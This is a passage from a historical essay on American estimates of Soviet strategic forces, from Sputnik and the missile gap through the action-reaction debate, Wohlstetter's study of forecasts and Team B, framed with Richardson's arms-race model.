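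In 1955 Eisenhower's administration had chosen the Navy's Vanguard, which still needed two new rocket stages and would not be ready until 1958, a year later than the Army's proposal. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) gives several reasons for the choice. Eisenhower wanted to keep missile secrets out of an open scientific project, and he didn't want satellite work to slow down the missiles. He also hoped that a harmless scientific satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries, which the United States would need for spy satellites. Sputnik established that right for him, since no government protested when the satellite passed overhead. NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air* quotes Quarles's remark that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

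### What Washington expected

In December 1955 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957 they wrote that it could launch one that year and would probably make a major effort to be first. The CIA had also briefed a few senior members of Congress. Several officials had warned that coming second would hurt the United States. One of them, Eisenhower's adviser Nelson Rockefeller, in 1955 called the satellite effort "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

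Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's own journal, conclude that there was no surprise inside the government and no intelligence failure. The intelligence historian Vince Houghton, interviewed for Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), suspected that such accounts are sometimes meant to protect the agency's reputation. But Ryan and Keeley include evidence that is awkward for the CIA, such as its admission in a 1958 review that it had said the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957, not that they would. Its analysts also knew less about the R-7 missile than about the satellite. Days after the August announcement, the CIA's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny to a congressional subcommittee that the missile had flown.

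### From "not one iota" to NASA

Eisenhower first tried to calm the public. In *The President's News Conference* of 9 October (Eisenhower, 1957), he said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He said he had approved $22 million for the American satellite, then $66 million, then $110 million, and nobody had asked him for money to speed it up. He conceded that the launch proved the Soviets had a very powerful rocket.

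Eisenhower was calm partly because secret flights by American U-2 spy planes had brought back evidence that the Soviet Union was not far ahead in missiles. In November Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused.

On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 508 kilograms and carried a dog. Four days later Eisenhower announced on television that he was appointing James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser, and that a single director at the Pentagon would oversee all missile development. The Army finally got permission to launch a satellite. On 25 November Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on the satellite and missile programmes.

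Engineers had planned Vanguard's next flight as a test of the rocket. After Sputnik, officials brought it forward by several months and made it an attempt to orbit a satellite weighing about a kilogram and a half. On 6 December, in front of television cameras, the rocket rose a few feet, sank back and exploded. The Army's Explorer 1 reached orbit on 31 January 1958.

The larger measures followed over the next eight months. Most of them drew on something that existed before October.

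| Measure | Date | Before Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer 1 | January 1958 | The Army had proposed a satellite in 1955 and lost to the Navy |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon agency for advanced research | February 1958 | Critics already complained about duplication between the services, but the agency was new |
| Act creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | July 1958 | A civilian committee had run aeronautics research since 1915, and its staff became the core of NASA |
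| National Defense Education Act, about $1 billion over four years | September 1958 | Congress had already considered bills for federal scholarships, but the act provided student loans and graduate fellowships instead |

Congress also gave the National Science Foundation $134 million for 1959, almost $100 million more than the year before.

The table omits American ICBMs because they already had top priority. Eisenhower agreed to more defence spending than he thought necessary, but kept it well below what others wanted. The clearest escalation was in space and education, where Sputnik brought votes and money to ideas that had lacked them.

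### Who was alarmed

Polls do not support the usual story that the American public panicked over Sputnik. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them a year later for a seminar recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). Gallup found that only about half of Americans were surprised. In a survey by the Opinion Research Corporation, 13 percent thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65 percent believed the United States could launch its own satellite within a month. Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it occurred in Washington, where leaders mistook newspaper coverage for public opinion.

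Some evidence points the other way. Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency, the government's overseas publicity service, wrote an informal analysis, which NASA has since summarised. The agency referred to "near-hysteria" in the United States and concluded that this had made friendly countries more worried too. The poll questions Michael cited are better evidence about ordinary Americans, though none asked directly whether people feared a missile attack. Eisenhower's popularity fell to its lowest point in April 1958, but the country was also in a recession.

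Historians disagree mainly about how to judge Eisenhower. Robert Divine thinks Eisenhower was right to avoid drastic measures but failed to persuade Americans that they were safe. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most people never panicked, and that politicians and journalists produced the crisis, some out of fear and others because they saw that the president was vulnerable.

Newspapers, politicians and military figures added to the alarm. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, by Wilkinson, shows how quickly newspapers such as the *Chicago Daily Tribune* treated the satellite as proof of a Soviet ICBM. Senator Richard Russell told Congress that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapons" beyond doubt. He was one of the few members whom the CIA had kept informed, so the satellite is unlikely to have shocked him. Army officers told reporters that they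 could have beaten the Russians by a year, and von Braun begged the incoming defence secretary for permission to launch within sixty days. On 21 October, *Aviation Week* revealed that American radar in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. Many editors took this as proof of government negligence, though evidence that the government had known all along might have reassured people.

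### The surprise in Moscow

Soviet leaders had not planned the launch as a psychological blow to the United States. The Politburo approved it on 26 September as one item among many. On 5 October *Pravda*'s main headline was about preparations for winter, and the satellite got a few dry paragraphs. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said afterwards that he congratulated the engineers and "calmly went to bed". His son remembered him talking excitedly about the satellite all evening, but Khrushchev could have been delighted without foreseeing the American reaction.

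The next day's *Pravda* gave almost its whole front page to Sputnik. The lead story came from New York and quoted an American scientist's congratulations. The Soviet government was learning from Western reactions how much its achievement mattered.

Khrushchev then asked Korolev for something new in time for the anniversary of the Russian Revolution, a month away. Harford's source is Georgi Grechko, an engineer who said he heard this from Korolev. Korolev's team designed and built Sputnik 2 in about four weeks. Its launch helped the Army get permission for Explorer, so within a month each side had reacted to the other. Khrushchev was responding to the American outcry, though, since the United States had not yet launched anything.

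### Was the alarm justified?

The R-7 was little more capable on 4 October than it had been on 21 August, but people outside the government now knew more about it. In Richardson's equation for country X, this is like X suddenly correcting an underestimate of Y's level. With the coefficients used earlier, correcting an underestimate of 8 immediately raises X's rate of arming by 4, even though Y has done nothing new. Some Americans then overestimated the Soviet Union, believing it had a weapon that was ready to use.

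The best defence of the reaction is that Americans responded to good evidence as soon as they had it. Before October they had little, since the August announcement was only a claim by a secretive government. But anyone with a suitable radio could check that Sputnik was in orbit, and a rocket powerful enough to put it there could also carry a heavy load across an ocean. Khrushchev himself made this argument to the *New York Times*. Eisenhower's staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, recalled that what the satellite showed about Soviet missiles was also what mattered to the president. Quarles told the National Security Council on 10 October that Soviet rocketry was better than the United States had believed.

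They were right about the rocket, but a satellite does not have to survive re-entry or hit a target, and Soviet engineers had not yet solved those problems. Eisenhower told reporters that nobody could know whether the missile was useful in war without knowing its accuracy. Senator Stuart Symington, one of his loudest critics, accepted part of this. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ike Scientists Plan Discussions on Missiles* (1957), he said that the Soviet Union had no operational ICBM yet but would have one within two or three years. Since missiles take years to build, it was reasonable to start preparing at once, but nobody could tell from Sputnik how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

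The whole response is harder to defend as proportionate to the missile threat. Most students who borrowed under the 1958 education act would not become engineers until the 1960s, and a civilian space agency did nothing to protect American bombers on the ground. These programmes may well have been worthwhile, but they were a response to a broader fear of falling behind in science, which depended heavily on who came first. If von Braun had launched a satellite on the Jupiter-C in September 1956, the R-7 could still have flown the following August and would have been just as dangerous, but Congress would have had much less reason to create NASA in response to a Soviet satellite that came second.

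## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles that never existed. In February 1960, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have between 140 and 200 missile launchers by the middle of 1961. It had four by then, and the United States had 42. Within days of the final correction to the estimate, the American defence secretary proposed building about a thousand missiles of a new type.

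### The bomber gap

American officials had already made a similar mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show on 13 July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers flying past, and Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many. The planes had probably circled out of sight and flown past again. A year later a U-2 pilot photographed about 30 Bisons at one airfield, and analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases, although the other bases had no Bisons.

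Fred Kaplan tells much of this story in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents. In 1956, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. Analysts had measured the floor space of the Bison factory in Moscow and assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would keep getting faster and that a second factory would follow. They also believed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to attack a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. The two arguments seemed to confirm each other, but neither was based on a count of aircraft.

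CIA economists discovered from tail numbers in photographs that the Air Force had overestimated production of the Soviet Bison bomber. They saw planes whose numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

Meanwhile, the Air Force had pressed for faster B-52 production. By 1961 it had 555 B-52s, compared with about 150 Soviet heavy bombers. The B-52 was entering service before the air show, so the scare can explain only part of that fleet.

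### Five hundred missiles

Air Force intelligence dropped its bomber forecast after Sputnik, when it could argue that the Soviet Union had switched to missiles. According to Kaplan, it kept the figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

The table compares the Air Force's figures with the main forecasts in successive National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the American intelligence agencies. Most of the numbers come from a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in the same collection. Those for August 1960 are the CIA's preferred figures, which also appear in the agency's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The 1957 and 1958 estimates counted missiles, and the later ones counted launchers.

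| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 by the end of 1961 in a crash programme | no dissent | 500 by the end of 1962 | no dissent |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960 | no dissent | 500 in 1961 or 1962 | no dissent |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
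| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Later found | 4 | | 91 | |

The table supports the common account, in which the Air Force exaggerated and the CIA was reasonable, only for the later years. In February 1960, the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was within everyone else's range. Army and Navy intelligence came closest, but their August 1960 forecast of 50 launchers by mid-1961 was still twelve times too high.

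### Why the error lasted

Greg Thielmann explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that US intelligence agencies estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and critics compared this with the number the United States planned to build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the agencies had begun to estimate what Soviet leaders would probably do instead. The change was sensible, but it lowered the estimates in an election year. Lyndon Johnson opened a Senate hearing that month by demanding to know why "the yardstick" had changed, and senators questioned Dulles, the CIA's director, harshly.

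Khrushchev encouraged Americans to overestimate the Soviet missile force. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production had begun. CIA analysts accepted that claim as fact. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

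There was good evidence against the forecasts by the summer of 1958, when the Soviet Union had test-fired only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Dulles that the true number must be much higher. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so six tests were too few for the forecast of 100 missiles in service by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier was right that the two figures were incompatible, but the error was in the forecast.

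Dulles's staff were slow to accept this view because they had no other forecast to replace the old one. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts learned that there had been 25 tests, when it had expected 30 to 40. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace. It still thought that 400 to 500 missiles might be ready by late 1962, as in the old forecast, although most of the reasons for that number no longer held.

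In early 1960 the agencies reviewed about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have based ICBMs. They could confirm only one, the test range. CIA analysts also calculated that a large deployment on the forecast schedule would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they could see no sign of them. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the August 1960 estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, states that nobody had positively identified an operational launch site. Because evidence was missing, the estimate relied partly on reasoning about what Soviet planners would want.

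The Air Force answered that the agencies had not looked everywhere. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, suggested the missiles were in barns and medieval monasteries. The agencies could disprove this only by searching the whole country.

Each service's estimate also suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one under Air Force control, while a small one would leave more money for the Army and Navy. But Air Force officers also sincerely believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority, and their forecasts followed from that belief. Suspicion of motives also did harm. Kaplan notes that the CIA and the Air Force dismissed the Army and Navy figures partly because those services had an obvious interest in low ones.

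### The Gaither report and the election

In 1957 Eisenhower asked a committee first chaired by H. Rowan Gaither to advise on protecting civilians from a nuclear attack. Its report reached him a month after Sputnik. The committee went well beyond civilian protection, warning that SAC's bombers were vulnerable to a surprise missile attack and urging the United States to strengthen its forces quickly. Eisenhower kept the report secret and ignored most of it, but somebody leaked the conclusions to the press.

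The committee was right that bombers parked close together on a few bases are vulnerable even to a modest number of missiles, and the Air Force responded sensibly by dispersing them and keeping some in the air. But the urgency depended on the forecasts, and the members did not know how weak those were. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had the same problem. They tried to be cautious by checking whether their conclusions still held if the Soviet Union attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. But after 1958 they no longer received the full national estimates, so they did not know that some agencies were predicting only 50.

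John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. According to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, his opponent, Richard Nixon, would not rebut the charge because that would have revealed secret intelligence. Some people have wondered whether Kennedy knew the charge was false. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Dulles briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960. When Kennedy asked how the United States compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department.

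That briefing is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. Nine days later the agencies adopted the August estimate, in which Dulles backed a forecast of 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. If Dulles gave Kennedy a similar figure, Kennedy had official support for expecting a gap in ICBMs, though not for ignoring America's large lead in bombers.

Eisenhower also lacked proof when he doubted the missile gap. The U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he had stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. He was sceptical because he had asked Goodpaster, his staff secretary, what had happened to the bomber gap, and Goodpaster had reported that analysts had merely assumed the factories and production rates it was based on.

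### The satellite photographs

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk. Eisenhower ended the flights. That August, on its fourteenth attempt, the secret CORONA programme recovered usable film from a satellite. That mission covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp, but analysts needed coverage more than detail because they were trying to rule out missile sites.

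The intelligence agencies also began to understand why there were so few Soviet missiles. The only Soviet ICBM in service was the R-7, the rocket that had launched Sputnik, which needed enormous launch facilities and could not hold its fuel for long. Because the tests continued, analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. In October 1960 a different missile exploded at the test range, killing the commander of the Soviet rocket forces, and the agencies gradually realised that the Soviet Union was developing a replacement. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

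By the summer, analysts could compare suspected missile sites with photographs of real ones, and they ruled many out. The new estimate of 21 September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and the Air Force still dissented. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the gap, reported the new figures in the *Washington Post*.

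### What the United States built

In Richardson's equations, a country responds to its rival's current level of arms. But missiles take years to build, so American planners responded to a forecast of Soviet capability several years ahead, which depended on decisions Soviet leaders had not yet made.

The fear seems to have had little effect on the first American ICBMs. In November 1957 the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. In mid-1961 it had 36 Atlas missiles and six of the larger Titans. The government did put money into other projects after Sputnik. It started or accelerated about a dozen strategic programmes, by the CIA collection's count.

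According to an extract from Shapley's *Promise and Power* posted in 2013, Kennedy sped up the Polaris programme of missile-carrying submarines on 30 January 1961, soon after taking office. On 28 March he announced a second acceleration, to 29 submarines and 464 missiles, and the plan later grew to 41 submarines and 656 missiles. He also doubled production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM that crews could launch from underground silos within minutes.

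Between the two Polaris decisions, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that he saw no missile gap. TIME's *The Missile Gap Flap* treated this as the new administration's first embarrassment, and Republicans called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign". But the official estimates of Soviet missiles did not fall close to the true number until September, so the spring programme was still partly a response to the supposed gap.

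The Minuteman decision is harder to explain this way. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 900 Minuteman missiles in silos and 100 on mobile launchers by mid-1967. The White House received the memo just after 23 September 1961, within days of the estimate that ended belief in the gap. Including other ICBMs and Polaris, the United States would then have 1,887 missiles, about fifteen times as many as in mid-1961.

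McNamara began planning, though, before he had all the facts. Belief in the gap was fading by then, but the old fears still affected his figures. *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (LeMay, 1961), in which the Air Force's chief of staff protested that the numbers were too low, shows that McNamara had circulated his proposals on 29 August. The September draft put the number of Soviet launchers at 25 to 50, more than the new estimate allowed, and its forecast of 200 to 400 for mid-1964 matched the one the agencies had made in June. McNamara pointed out that his plan would give the United States about 850 ICBMs in 1964, as many as the Soviet Union would have on the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast.

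McNamara had other reasons. He wanted enough weapons left after a Soviet attack to strike Soviet bases as well as cities, and his list of targets for 1967 included between 450 and 1,300 ICBM sites, most of which did not exist yet. He described extra production capacity as a "hedge" in case the Soviet Union built faster than expected. He was also resisting the Air Force, which wanted 2,300 Minutemen in silos and 300 mobile ones. He calculated that the larger force the services wanted would destroy no more of Soviet industry in 1965 than his own, about 80 percent in the middle case.

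The same reasoning could have supported a smaller force than McNamara's. State Department officials argued in *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963) that fewer Minutemen would be enough. By then the Soviet Union had about 90 launchers. When he planned the 1968 budget, McNamara was still recommending 1,000 Minutemen in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*.

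In a stable Richardson race, a country that finds it has overestimated its rival gradually returns to a lower level of arms. The United States corrected its overestimate of Soviet missiles in 1961 but did not cut its own planned buildup. Production lines, the Air Force's demands and McNamara's theory of nuclear war were reasons to continue, and in Richardson's model they belong in the grievance term. The false belief probably made the buildup earlier and larger, but nobody can say how many of the thousand Minutemen were due to it. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said that satellite photographs had shown American guesses to be far off and that "we were building things we didn't need to build".

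### Did the Soviet Union respond?

If the American buildup then provoked a Soviet one, the missile gap was partly self-fulfilling. McNamara argued publicly in 1967 that each side had been reacting to the other, and he had already written in his 1961 memo that future Soviet numbers would depend partly on American decisions. He also rejected a force able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because Soviet leaders would probably find it intolerable and might start an arms race.

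The timing of the Soviet buildup fits a response to Minuteman. The Soviet Union had 38 launchers in mid-1962, when the United States was preparing to install hundreds of Minutemen, and Khrushchev could no longer make up the difference by bluffing. New launch sites took about two years to complete, so a Soviet decision to match Minuteman would have shown up in the middle of the decade. By December 1966, according to the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs in hardened sites faster than American analysts had forecast a year earlier.

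But Soviet leaders may have wanted a large force anyway. In September 1961 American analysts believed that the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to build only a few R-7s while developing a better missile, and that they wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (Office of the Historian, 1963) attributed the programme to Soviet political aims, a wish to deter the West and preparations for a possible war. Deterrence depends partly on what the other side has, so the programme could still have been partly a reaction to Minuteman. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) raised a different objection, pointing out that the United States went on to underestimate Soviet deployments for much longer than it had overestimated them, while its own spending on strategic forces fell.

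The test record is firmer evidence of Soviet intentions than the word of the analysts who described them in 1961, because those analysts had been badly wrong before. The missile that exploded on the launch pad in October 1960, before Kennedy won the election, was one of the two types that the Soviet Union would deploy in quantity by 1963. American plans may have affected how many missiles the Soviet Union eventually built, but they cannot explain why it was developing a replacement for the R-7.

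## Whether the United States and the Soviet Union were reacting to each other

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles in the numbers that Americans had feared in 1960. In a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, Robert McNamara, still the American defence secretary, now argued that nuclear buildups on either side "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race.

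Michael Krepon reprints the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) and shows how much McNamara's views had changed. In December 1962, McNamara had privately advised President Kennedy to "buy twice what any reasonable person would say is required". By 1967, according to *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He calculated that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

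McNamara still thought planners had to assume "a worst plausible case". If both sides do this, each makes a lasting overestimate, like the one of 8 that raised both arsenals in the Richardson example. He also thought governments reacted to what a rival might realistically build, as American planners had during the missile gap.

### How missile defence led to more warheads

The standard example of action and reaction is anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which use interceptor missiles to shoot down incoming warheads. Each superpower relied on being able to strike back after an attack, and a good enough defence on one side would take that ability away from the other. McNamara therefore argued that a heavy American system would lead the Soviet Union to add enough missiles to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He had made the case against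 missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

The United States was already reacting to Soviet defences. In December 1966 McNamara told President Johnson that the Soviet Union had begun to build an anti-ballistic missile system around Moscow, and that a second type of system elsewhere might also be able to stop missiles. The obvious response was to send more warheads than the defences could handle. American engineers were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States began to deploy them in 1970.

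The defence they were meant to overwhelm hardly existed. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official in the 1960s, gave figures from memory in a comment published with Wohlstetter's *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974). American analysts had at one time expected about 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones, he wrote, but by 1974 the Soviet Union had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The system outside Moscow turned out to be for shooting down aircraft.

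MIRVs then became a reason for missile defence. In 1970 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird warned that a large Soviet missile, the SS-9, might carry MIRVs by mid-1971 and threaten American missiles in their silos. The US government used such forecasts to justify Safeguard, its ABM system. The first Soviet missiles with MIRVs entered service in 1975.

George Rathjens, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had served on defence advisory panels, generalised from cases like these in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (Scientific American, April 1969). He thought recent decisions by the two countries might leave both less secure. In a passage that Krepon quotes, he argued that curbing the race required reducing uncertainty about the adversary's capabilities and intentions. This follows from worst-case planning, because planners who know less about an adversary have to prepare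 for a greater threat.

Nitze drew a different conclusion from the same history. Soviet engineers had designed and tested one system, called Griffon, against both aircraft and missiles. According to Nitze, they gave up on using it against missiles because it would not work against American MIRVs and decoys. If so, the American reaction led the Soviets to abandon the missile defence that had prompted it, and the exchange ended instead of escalating. But Nitze was inferring Soviet motives from Washington. The two governments also agreed by treaty in 1972 to limit ABM systems, and a 1974 protocol allowed each only one site with 100 launchers.

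### Wohlstetter's fifty-one forecasts

Wohlstetter made the main challenge to McNamara and Rathjens. He reasoned that if exaggerated fears drove the arms race, American forecasts of Soviet forces should usually have been too high. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter 1974) tested this with 51 newly declassified forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1971. Each forecast gave a high and a low figure for a future year.

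| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | High figure too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |

The last column understates the errors, because each total included weapons that the Soviet Union already had or had started to build. Wohlstetter also compared the forecast increases with the real ones. On average, the Soviet Union added three times as many ICBMs as the midpoint of the forecast, and twice as many submarine-launched missiles.

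Wohlstetter chose his evidence well, because defence secretaries used these figures to justify their programmes. The figures are therefore a fair record of perceived capability, or at least of what officials told Congress. His "actual" numbers are official American counts made after deployment, by then based on satellite photographs.

The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, finds the same pattern in the secret estimates. In October 1964 the agencies forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. Analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only to deter an attack and that a few hundred missiles would be enough. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and was building more than 1,000.

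This weakens Wohlstetter's case against the action-reaction model. Anyone who believed that the Soviet Union would respond to Minuteman should have forecast a large Soviet buildup. The analysts went wrong partly because they expected too little reaction.

By Garthoff's count, the United States added 1,060 missile launchers and heavy bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 between 1968 and 1972. This looks like a delayed Soviet response, though the match is weaker than the totals suggest because the Soviet Union aimed about 310 of its ICBMs at targets in Europe and Asia, replacing older missiles of shorter range.

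Critics of the model also drew on the second of those periods, when the United States had stopped adding launchers but the Soviet Union had not. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative* (2021), which attacks the model, points out that the model's supporters expect American restraint to lead other countries to show restraint. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, complained that the Soviets built up whatever the United States did, even "when we slow down".

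But the United States was still building up its arsenal, by putting more warheads on each missile instead of adding missiles. According to Garthoff, it had 9,200 strategic warheads and bombs in 1980, and the Soviet Union had 6,000. A Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen the United States pulling ahead in the same years that an American who counted missiles saw restraint.

### A race with falling budgets

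In his second article, Wohlstetter asked whether there was any race to explain. In 1974 dollars, American spending on strategic forces exceeded $19 billion in three of the years between 1956 and 1961. By 1974 it had fallen to $6.77 billion, an average drop of about 8 percent a year. The arsenal's explosive power had peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. New missiles attracted public attention, but hardly anyone noticed the Air Force retiring nearly 1,500 B-47 bombers. Soviet strategic spending meanwhile rose steadily, roughly in line with the Soviet economy. Wohlstetter thought it odd to call this a race when the two countries' spending was moving in different directions.

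Wohlstetter also questioned the link between fear and spending. McNamara rejected a heavy ABM system as a waste of money because Soviet offensive forces were large and could grow further, so a bigger threat led to less building. In the early 1950s, by contrast, Americans spent heavily on air defence partly because they underestimated how soon they would face rockets, which it could not stop. Wohlstetter wrote that if a "reaction" can include doing nothing or cutting back, the action-reaction model is no more than a "portentous tautology".

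These arguments are strong evidence against an uncontrolled spiral, which some of McNamara's followers believed in, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the two sides influenced each other. In a stable Richardson race, a country can react strongly to its rival and still reduce its forces if its grievances shrink or its own costs weigh more heavily.

Budgets are also an awkward measure of a missile force, because a country spends most while it is buying missiles and less once they are in their silos. Purchases correspond to dx/dt, the rate of arming, and the thousand Minutemen to x, the level of arms. American strategic spending could therefore fall by two thirds without any reduction in the missiles that worried Soviet planners.

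Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two supporters of arms control, answered Wohlstetter's first article in the same journal. They denied that serious analysts thought the United States always overestimated the Soviet Union. In their view, Americans were slow to believe that the Soviets could invent a weapon, then too quick to assume that they could mass-produce it, and later surprised by how long production continued. Wohlstetter had documented only the third error.

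Halperin and Stone's better argument was that Wohlstetter had counted the wrong forecasts, because the ones that led to new American weapons were too high. American officials used expected Soviet ABMs to justify MIRVs, and expected Soviet MIRVs to justify the Safeguard ABM system. In 1967 McNamara said that China might test a long-range missile that year, and officials used the expected Chinese force to justify Sentinel, an earlier ABM system. According to Halperin and Stone, the test did not come until 1973.

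Halperin and Stone probably have the stronger argument about MIRVs, because McNamara told Congress that American forces had to be ready for Soviet missile defences. Their examples are somewhat selective, though. Officials who want a new weapon will quote the most alarming forecast they can find, so a high forecast attached to a new programme may be an excuse for it. Some of Wohlstetter's other critics overstated their case. An article in The New York Review of Books claimed that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the estimated worst case, but the number of Soviet missiles or bombers exceeded it in 42 of the 51 forecasts Wohlstetter examined.

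### Team B

American estimates soon went from too low back to too high. Garthoff writes that the low forecasts of the 1960s made officials more worried when they saw how many missiles the Soviet Union had built. In 1976 CIA director George Bush let a group of outside critics, known as Team B, study the secret evidence and write their own assessment. Team B concluded that the intelligence agencies had been complacent and that the Soviet Union might soon feel strong enough to challenge the West directly.

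According to Garthoff, virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. It also predicted a mobile ABM system that never appeared. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a new way to detect submarines without sound, and treated that as a bad sign. It described an "intense military buildup", but Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* cites the historian Anne Cahn's finding that the growth of Soviet military spending was starting to slow at that time.

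The CIA's own estimates were not much better in this period. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest official forecasts of Soviet missile warheads were too high. The agency believed Soviet defence spending had been growing by 4 or 5 percent a year since 1976. In 1982 its analysts found that the rate was only about 2 percent, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. By then officials under both Carter and Reagan had used the supposed gap in spending to argue for larger American budgets.

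Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates. He traces one of the most important errors in them, an exaggerated view of Soviet missile accuracy, to Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978 that went better than analysts had expected.

American estimates of Soviet missile forces were too high until 1961, too low for most of the next decade and too high again from the late 1970s. Each mistake seems to have contributed to the next. Wohlstetter suggested that embarrassment over the missile gap had encouraged the low forecasts, which then encouraged alarm. American perceptions of Soviet capability could therefore rise or fall for reasons that had little to do with Soviet actions at the time.

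### Reasons at home

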